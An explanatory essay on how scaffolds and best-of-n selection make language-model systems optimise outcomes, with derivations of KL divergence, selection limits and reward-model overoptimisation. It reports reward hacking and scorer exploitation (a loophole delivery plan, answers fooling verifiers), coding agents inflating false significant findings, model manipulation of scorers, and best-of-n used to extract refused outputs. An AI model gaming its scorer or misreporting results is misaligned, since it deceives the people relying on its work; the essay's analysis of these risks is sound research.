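# How scaffolding and selection at inference time turn predictive AI models into outcome optimisers

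## What turns a predictor into a system that pursues outcomes?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A model with only this training is a predictor, because the training did not depend on what effects its outputs would have in the world. Software around the model can introduce that dependence. A program can request a hundred answers and keep the one that does best on some test. It can search through partial answers and extend the promising ones, or it can carry out what the model proposes, report the result back and request another proposal. All this happens at inference time, when people use the finished model, and it leaves the model's internal parameters unchanged. The whole system may still come to select outputs for their results, and the model's behaviour by itself is then a poor guide to the system's behaviour.

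### A distribution over continuations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any finite sequence of tokens, a model returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes this as a function from token sequences to probability distributions over the vocabulary. To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

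p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each time someone asks a question, they get one draw from this spread of possible answers. Developers can shape the draw a little. The sampling strategies in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) exclude some tokens, or sharpen or flatten the probabilities. At the extreme, greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. This is already a kind of optimisation, though an approximate one. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) that taking the most likely token at each step need not produce the most likely text. Greedy decoding also optimises only for probability under the model, and a likely answer resembles the answers in the training data, whether or not those were good.

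### Generator, scorer, selection rule, executor

Any wrapped system can be split into four parts. A generator, in the simplest case the language model plus a sampling method, produces candidates. A scorer ranks the candidates, or accepts or rejects each one. It might be a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which output people would prefer, or an outcome verifier, which checks a result, as unit tests do for software. A selection rule uses the scores to choose a candidate, such as the highest-scoring one or the first that passes. Finally, something carries out the choice. The system is working as a tool if a person reads the output and decides what to do with it, and as an agent if software carries it out directly.

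Most of the trouble starts with the scorer. Welleck and colleagues suppose that a user has some measure of how acceptable an output is. A reward function stands in for that measure, and the scoring function that the software computes may stand in for the reward function. The number used to select outputs (the proxy score) can therefore be two steps removed from what the user wants from the output (its true quality). They add that designers typically do not know how to measure acceptability.

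Suppose a wholesaler with three vans and forty customers asks a model for a cheaper delivery plan. Sampled once, the model will probably return the kind of plan people write, one that groups the stops by district, fills the vans and avoids rush hour. The plan may save money, but no step in the process has checked whether it does.

Now suppose a program draws 100 plans from the same model, runs each through a simulator that adds up fuel and wages, and keeps the cheapest. The model could have produced any of these plans in a single draw, but the cheapest is likely to be unusual. A plan with a one-in-a-hundred chance per draw turns up at least once in about 63% of such batches. The cheapest plan might merge two rounds in a way no dispatcher had considered, or it might leave out the three most distant customers if the simulator counts costs but not missed deliveries.

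In the third arrangement, the program carries out the model's proposals. The model proposes moving Tuesday's round to five in the morning, the software changes the schedule, and the week's recorded cost is added to the model's prompt for its next proposal. The software keeps changes that cut the cost and reverses the rest. After ten weeks, every change still in the wholesaler's schedule is there because it cut the cost when the software tried it, even though the model's parameters are the same as on the first day.

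The second and third systems are outcome optimisers because they meet two conditions. The score depends on predicted results (the simulator) or observed ones (the recorded cost), and the system uses that score to select. A system that only records costs on a dashboard fails the second condition, because the record changes nothing. If a scorer instead rates how professional each plan sounds, the system fails the first condition. It still optimises, possibly very strongly, but for appearance. The boundary is a little soft only because a knowledgeable reader of a plan is partly forecasting how it would go.

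 Proofs are a harder case, because there the text is itself the product, and a checker that reads it closely is checking the result.

### What the scaffold adds

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold or a harness. *SIA* (2026) uses both words for every fixed part of an agent other than the model's weights: the standing instructions, the code that routes requests to tools, and the code that extracts an answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, separates the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which adds tools and memory. The distinction matters little for optimisation, so "scaffold" can cover both.

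Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe a minimal agent loop. The context starts as the user's input. In each round, the model reads the context and either stops or requests that a computer run a program. The program's output is added to the context, and the next round begins. They note that a single pass through a fixed-precision model is a bounded computation, whereas a finite model with external memory can in principle compute anything a computer can. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as a degenerate agent, one that gets one turn and takes no external action. Many designs fall between a single call and the full loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) moves from direct generation to best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n draws,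 and then to a search in which a controller picks each next step and ends unpromising branches.

The scaffold around a model can greatly affect its output. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark from changing the scaffold around a fixed model. Liu compares models with and without Rethlas, a scaffold in which one agent writes a proof and another, starting from a fresh context, lists its errors and gaps, repeating until the list is empty. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes. The comparison is only suggestive, because Liu reports just three such problems and ran the "alone" model through its web interface at its strongest setting, which is also a scaffold.

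Selecting on observed results can produce false findings even when the agent doesn't intend to mislead. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier coding agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. An analysis fixed in advance would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance about 5% of the time, but the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. Here the proxy score is the p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, and true quality is whether the effect exists. Gunsilius and colleagues stress that inspecting the data and revising the analysis after seeing the results is enough to invalidate the 5% error rate. The request for something compelling surely pushed the rates up, and these were commercial agents rather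 than bare predictors, so the scaffold was not the only cause.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The wholesaler's simulator starts its search afresh for each request, whereas a dispatcher with twenty years' experience might write a good plan straight away because the searching happened long ago. Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* draws this distinction for AI systems. Direct optimisation searches for the best response to the problem at hand, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves. Amortised optimisation uses many past examples to learn a mapping from problems to solutions, then applies that mapping to new problems. The term comes from accounting, because the heavy computation needed to learn the mapping is spread over many uses that each take little computation.

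With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution according to its score, while an amortised one would arrive at the best possible estimate of which solutions its data make likely. Millidge gives the example of asking for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the problem of aligning AI with human aims. A perfect predictor of today's internet would write what people today imagine that book to contain, because the book itself is not in the data. A search whose scorer can recognise a correct solution is not pulled towards typical answers in this way, although best-of-n can only find answers that the model has some chance of producing.

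Millidge therefore expects direct and amortised optimisers to differ in safety. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortised optimiser's behaviour should stay near its training data, apart from errors of generalisation. Most strong systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo used learned judgements to choose which moves its search examined, and a language model inside a search serves much the same purpose.

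A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* compared two ways of using the same reward model. Developers can train the language model against it, so that one draw usually scores well, or they can leave the language model unchanged, draw many outputs and filter them by score. The reward model shapes the output either way, but the extra computation happens during training in the first case and at inference in the second. Another commenter objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires, so a network might be searching internally during what looks like plain prediction. Millidge accepts this possibility but thinks that current architectures make powerful internal search hard. The objection has some force, and it means that finding no search in the scaffold does not rule out search inside the network.

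### The pure predictor as a limiting case

Many models now in use have had substantial training beyond prediction. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) documents the stages of training in unusual detail. The team's largest model first learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of text. It then trained with the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens, which now included agent trajectories, or records of tasks worked through step by step with tools. The text it learned to predict therefore included the behaviour of agents even before any training with rewards began.

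The team next used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of the model for five areas, including search and tool use. Each version acted in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and an update made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five versions into one model. In Millidge's terms this is still amortised optimisation, because outcomes were used to adjust the model during training, and the finished model can respond without scoring outcomes again.

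Commercial models have a similar history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models trained through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, trying different strategies and recognising mistakes. A single output from such a model can contain several candidates and reasons for rejecting most of them, so generation, scoring and selection can all happen within one piece of text. Millidge had already described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation. Reid and colleagues argue that a scaffold is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, and they attribute much of the ability of today's agents to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

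An experiment that wraps a plain predictor isolates the effect of the scaffold far better than one that wraps a model like Astra, because Astra has already undergone selection in training. With either kind of model, the four parts leave several questions open. How far does keeping the best of n draws move the output from what the model would ordinarily write? When the scorer is a learned model of human preference, what happens to true quality as selection gets stronger, and does checking actual outcomes prevent any decline? Does repeating the selection, inside a search tree or a loop that acts, find ways of scoring well that single answers would miss, and which limits prevent this? People also disagree about whether a predictor under heavy search is as dangerous as a model with its own goals, and whether many systems will remain tools for long under commercial pressure.

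## How much optimisation does best-of-n sampling add?

Best-of-n sampling generalises the wholesaler's second arrangement. Software sends a model the same prompt n times, scores each output separately and returns the one with the highest score. Its effect follows from a few lines of probability, and most of the result holds for every model and every scorer.

Later papers usually credit best-of-n sampling to two OpenAI projects. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to pick summaries with a reward model, and Nakano and colleagues used it in 2021 to pick answers from a model that searched the web. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, even best-of-4 made people like the output significantly more.

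*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes two methods that are now standard for using extra computation on a question, which are drawing many answers at once and letting the model write one much longer answer. The two methods overlap, because the reinforcement learning that teaches models to use long answers also draws many outputs per prompt to estimate rewards.

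A drawback of best-of-n sampling is that the model must generate n outputs for every request. Developers can avoid this by training a model on the selected outputs. Meta did this with Llama 2, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a model to imitate the distribution of best-of-n outputs, so that a single draw is roughly as good as the best of n. In Millidge's terms, such training converts direct optimisation into amortised optimisation. Attackers also use best-of-n sampling, drawing repeatedly until a model produces something it would normally refuse to write.

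### Which outputs win

Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y in one draw, and let F(y) be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than y. Suppose for now that no two outputs tie. For y to win, one draw must produce it and the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, which happens with probability F(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one that produces y, so the selected output has the density

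q(y) = n × F(y)^(n−1) × p(y)

With n = 4, an output of median score is half as likely as in a single sample (4 × 0.5³), and one at the very top is four times as likely. Only outputs above the 63rd percentile become more likely. With n = 100, that threshold rises to about the 95th percentile. An output at the 99th percentile is 37 times as likely as in a single sample, while one at the 90th, which most people would call a good answer, is almost never selected.

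Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the outputs rank, so doubling every score, or adding a million to the best one, doesn't change which output is selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to simplify the analysis, replacing each score with its percentile among the model's outputs. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however the original scores were distributed, so the same arithmetic applies to poems, proofs and delivery plans.

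### Measuring the shift in nats

Researchers usually express the strength of selection as a KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = the sum over all y of q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The ratio q(y)/p(y) is how many times as likely the output y is with selection as without it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that selection returns. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

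For best-of-n, the ratio is n × u^(n−1), where u is the winner's percentile written as a number between 0 and 1. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. All n draws fall below a given u with probability u^n, and from this it follows that the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) set out the same derivation in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, and the result is

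KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100, and grows very slowly after that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n on GPT-3 models trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. Increasing the number of draws per prompt from 1,000 to 60,000 raised the total only from about 6 nats to about 10.

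Even the smallest batch, best-of-2, adds a sizeable amount of optimisation, at 0.19 nats. Choi and colleagues study how human ratings respond to gentle selection, and they test their predictions only up to 0.10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though papers had treated it as exact for years. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. With n draws, the system returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2^n. At most, selection can make the system return 1 every time. That doubles the probability of 1 and gives a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula keeps rising with n.

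The formula works well when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for n = 100 and a δ of one in a million. Any particular wording of a page-long reply is far less likely than one in a million, so the formula is practically exact for long texts. It can be badly off for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues gave an instruction-following version of Google's Gemma model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the gap between the formula and the actual value was clear by about 20 draws.

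Ties have a similar effect. If a fifth of a model's programs pass a set of tests and every pass gets the same score, the KL divergence can never exceed ln 5, or 1.6 nats, because once a batch contains one passing program, further draws can't improve the best score.

### The n-fold limit

The factor n × F(y)^(n−1) can't exceed n, because F(y) is at most 1. Best-of-n therefore makes any output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample from the model.

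A second argument for the same limit doesn't depend on the scorer. Suppose a behaviour appears in a single draw with probability b. The chance that it appears anywhere in a batch of n is 1 − (1 − b)^n, which is never more than n × b. Selection can only return something from the batch, so the limit holds even with ties, a noisy scorer, or a scorer that an attacker designed to find the worst output available. It also implies that the KL divergence is at most ln n for any rule that picks one output from the batch. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) gives that bound for a version of best-of-n that adds random noise to the scores before choosing.

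The limit is reassuring only when n is small compared with the number of draws it typically takes for the bad behaviour to appear. Suppose the model proposes the delivery plan that leaves out the three most distant customers once in 10,000 draws, and the simulator always ranks that plan cheapest. With a single draw, the wholesaler gets this plan 0.01% of the time. With best-of-100 the figure is about 1%, almost exactly the hundredfold increase that the limit allows. It rises to 9.5% with best-of-1,000 and 63% with best-of-10,000.

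Testing the model one output at a time would probably miss the loophole. Someone who read 1,000 separate plans would have a 90% chance of seeing no example of it, and could reasonably conclude that the model doesn't produce such plans. If a company then put the same model behind a best-of-1,000 wrapper, nearly one request in ten would return a plan that uses the loophole. Over a million requests, the unwrapped model would return about 100 such plans, and best-of-100 would return nearly 10,000.

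KL divergence is a poor way to detect this kind of problem. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five possible outputs, in which the top-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the divergence soon levels off at about 1.4 nats, when the best of the four common outputs is almost always selected, and it starts to climb again only as n approaches 10,000. Yet by n = 100 the rare output is already about 100 times as likely as it was without selection. This adds less than 0.05 nats because KL divergence averages over the selected outputs, and the rare one is still only 1% of them. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence.

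The base rate b also depends on the model and the prompt. For a model that has only learned to predict text, b reflects how often such an output would appear in writing of that kind. Training with rewards could already have raised it. If earlier training against a similar simulator had raised the bad plan's base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, best-of-100 would return it more often than not. The limit applies to one round of selection on complete outputs, so a search that selects repeatedly and builds on each winner can exceed it.

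### Diminishing returns, with an exception

If the scores of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws therefore takes 900 extra draws and adds 0.7 of a standard deviation. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, finding that under strong assumptions the pressure that best-of-n puts on the score grows roughly like the square root of 2 ln n.

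In the table, the score column assumes normally distributed scores, the loophole column is for the 1-in-10,000 delivery plan, and the last column gives the chance that the winner outscores one new sample from the model.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of returning the loophole | Chance of outscoring a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
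| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 0.16% | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.2 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.9 | 63% | 99.99% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.3 | 99.8% | 99.998% |

Increasing n from 100 to 1,000 brings little further ordinary gain but makes the loophole almost ten times as likely. Large batches mainly increase the chance of getting rare outputs, which is useful when the rare output is a correct proof that the scorer can recognise, but undesirable when it is an exploit.

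Assuming that scores are normally distributed also leaves out loopholes with extreme scores. Suppose the loophole scores 20 standard deviations above the mean, because skipping the distant customers saves so much fuel. The average winning score would then be about 2.7 at n = 100, 4.8 at n = 1,000 and 14 at n = 10,000. Someone tracking that average would see returns flatten and then rise sharply, and might mistake the rise for a breakthrough.

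### Why best-of-n is hard to beat on its own terms

The last column of the table is the win rate, with ties counting as half a win. If we draw n + 1 outputs, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest, so without ties best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). This is the maximum win rate, since ties can only lower it, as Beirami and colleagues prove.

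A high win rate at a low KL divergence is useful because a system that stays close to the original model should keep most of that model's other abilities. The method with the highest possible win rate for a given divergence multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × F(y)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where a larger λ means stronger selection. Best-of-n multiplies the probability by F(y)^(n−1), which equals exp((n − 1) × ln F(y)), so it has the same form with ln F(y) in place of F(y). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n gives essentially the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model against a reward model, would reach if developers first rescaled the rewards in a particular way. It also shows that best-of-n achieves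 essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence.

At a divergence of 0.64 nats, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time, only slightly less often than the optimal method, which wins about 80.4%. A cruder rule is to keep drawing outputs until one passes a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to give the same divergence, this wins only about 74% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues point out that the threshold rule is more effective at raising the score for the same amount of computing, however. If the threshold lets a quarter of outputs pass, the rule needs four draws on average, the same as best-of-4. It then wins 87.5% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the model. Best-of-n is close to optimal for limiting how far the output drifts from the model, but developers who are short of computing power may care more about the score.

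Similar results hold for the average score, although they need more assumptions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n converges to the distribution with the highest expected score at a given divergence as outputs get longer. Their proof uses a toy model in which each token is independent of the others and the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the proof to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, which is closer to how language models work.

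In both proofs, n has to grow exponentially with the length of the output. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens would take about e^10, or 22,000, draws. Best-of-100 produces a divergence of less than 0.004 nats per token over the same length, so one round of selection shifts the distribution of long outputs very little per token.

The same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in score, partly because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. They conclude that KL divergence works well for tracking one method as it gets stronger but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

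All the win rates so far also come from the scorer that selected the outputs. A proof that best-of-n is nearly optimal by the simulator's own standard would not help the three distant customers. Sriraman and Block study how often people would prefer the selected output when the reward model only approximates their preferences. Huang and colleagues had earlier judged best-of-n by the average true quality of the outputs it selected, and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead judge it by true win rate, and measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical outputs in the wrong order. With these measures, best-of-n is optimal when n is chosen well.

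They justify the change by arguing that people usually supply only comparisons between pairs of answers, so a numerical "true quality" is partly an invention. That seems right for essays and chat. It is less convincing where outcomes have real magnitudes, because win rate counts a loss the same whether the answer was slightly worse or disastrous. The result also depends on choosing n well, since true quality can fall when n is too large. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) saw this in *From Curiosity to Caution* when they sampled 512 answers per maths problem from an instruction-following Llama model.

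## What happens to true quality when selection against a reward model is pushed hard?

Drawing more outputs can raise the best reward-model score in a batch but never lower it. The true quality of the top-scoring answer usually rises too at first, because a usable reward model ranks good answers above bad ones more often than not. With a weak reward model, true quality then peaks and falls, sometimes below that of a single answer drawn without selection. With a stronger one, true quality may peak only after more draws than researchers have tried.

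### An early case in school maths

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) saw true quality fall under hard selection in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 arithmetic problems that a bright middle-school pupil could solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict the mark. The verifier has no access to the right answer when it scores a new solution, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as a reward model.

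Choosing the top-scoring solution out of 100 raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. When the solution-writing model and the scorer each had 6 billion parameters, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to drop. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the scorer. A scorer much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, and they suspected that its scores often depended on coarse cues rather than the reasoning. This is one curve on one kind of problem, but accuracy was measured against an answer key, so the decline was a real loss of quality.

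### A larger reward model in place of people

Essays and advice have no answer key, and paying people to judge enough outputs to plot a precise curve would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and defined true quality as its score.

A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was better. The team set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used a proxy to select answers and checked the gold scores of those answers. Gold scores are scaled so that the average unselected answer scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

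One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 draws. From 100 draws, it picked a confused answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single prompts are uneven, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

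### The curve and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n follows from n by the formula given earlier. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score of the selected answers fits

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a curve fitted to them afterwards would be.

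The slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that d, R is back to zero, and the selected answers are on average no better than unselected ones.

The table works through this with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | d | Gain in true quality (invented coefficients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
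| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Selecting from 16 draws achieves nine tenths of the available gain in true quality. True quality peaks at 147 draws and falls by only 0.05 by 1,000 draws, but by 60,000 draws a third of the gain is gone. The proxy score rises steadily throughout the table, so someone who watched only that score would miss the decline.

The number of draws at which true quality peaks is extremely sensitive to β. Halving β would move the peak from 147 draws to about 24 million and double its height. A modest improvement in a reward model can therefore delay the decline beyond the number of draws any realistic experiment could use.

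### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell as proxies grew. More training data also raised the gold score and weakened the decline, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the effect of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many different comparisons helped considerably.

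The size of the model writing the answers mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The team tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

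For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β ln d). The logarithm grows more slowly than d, and the gold score took more KL divergence both to rise and to fall than it did with best-of-n. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

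These measurements all depend on the gold model, which is itself a fallible reward model. In the riddle example, it gave the highest score among the selected answers to one about a pothole, chosen from 30,000 draws, which scored 0.55 against 0.48 for "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. The gold model and the proxies came from the same family, so they may have shared some errors, and an answer that exploits a shared error would score well on both. The loss by human standards could then be larger than the curves suggest.

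### Noise and other causes of the fall

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. Gao and colleagues used this division to ask which forms could make true quality fall.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the score. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then

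expected true quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, an output with a proxy score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3. The score overstates quality by a growing amount, but expected quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed quality with independent noise that is either normal or very small. Their gold scores did fall, so this kind of noise cannot fully explain their results.

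"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in true quality mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when the extra text adds nothing or does harm. On this reading, α reflects the effect of noise, and β reflects failures outside the training distribution. Causal Goodhart would look like noise in these experiments. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but choosing a longer answer doesn't make it informative.

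Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the model producing the outputs deliberately manipulates the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this and cautioned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Models have become far more capable since 2022, so applying the formulas to a current model is riskier than applying them to a model from that time.

### Errors with heavy tails

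The result that noise alone is harmless depends on how the noise is distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed scoring errors, where the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose quality is normally distributed, but one output in a hundred has a scoring error above 10 standard deviations. Quality alone would produce a score that high in only about one output in 10²³, so almost every output that scores above 10 gets that score because of an error.

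Kwa and colleagues model selection as accepting only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of accepted outputs eventually returns to that of unselected outputs as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. Heavy tails also make KL divergence an even poorer warning sign, because a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence close to zero by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores.

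They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A targeted search for high-scoring token strings also found little sign of heavy tails. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.03, while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed a rare one with an extremely high score.

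Kwa and colleagues think quality fell in the OpenAI experiments, even if the errors had light tails, because the errors depended on quality. In one of their examples, a scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs that the scorer happens to overrate, however many outputs there are to choose from.

If best-of-n selection gives lower average quality than a single draw, the scorer's errors must favour bad outputs. When errors are independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely to win as a worse one, so selection can't lower average quality, even if the errors are heavy-tailed.

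### When wrong answers vary more than right ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n on questions with right and wrong answers as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If each group's scores follow a normal distribution, the top score among many draws is roughly the group's mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). The means decide which group has the higher top score when n is small, but as n grows, the group with the larger standard deviation overtakes the other.

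Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

As an invented example, suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 270,000. The formula gives only the rough scale of the best n, but like the earlier arithmetic, it shows that a small improvement in the scorer can move the turning point by orders of magnitude. Past that point, accuracy on the problem heads towards zero.

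Both groups have light tails here, so the fall doesn't require freakish scores. It only requires errors to vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. Accuracy can still improve from the first draw to the second, and it does if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Most tests of reward models measure something close to this frequency, which is a poor guide to the extreme scores that matter when n is large. Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models are consistent with this theory.

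### How much an imperfect scorer can cost

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) seek guarantees that hold for any distribution of scores. They measure the scorer's error, ε, as the root-mean-square gap between its scores and true quality over the model's ordinary outputs. They also use coverage, C, which compares the model with an ideal policy that gives only good answers. C is how many times more likely the ideal policy is than the model to give a particular answer, averaged over the ideal policy's answers, so a large C means poor coverage. If 2% of a model's answers are right and the ideal policy picks among those in their original proportions, C is 50.

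With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the average shortfall of best-of-n from the ideal is at most about

C/n + ε√n

The first term is the risk that no good answer turns up, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from scoring errors. Because of the n-fold limit, the mean squared error among the selected answers is at most n times its ordinary value, so the root-mean-square error is at most √n times its ordinary value.

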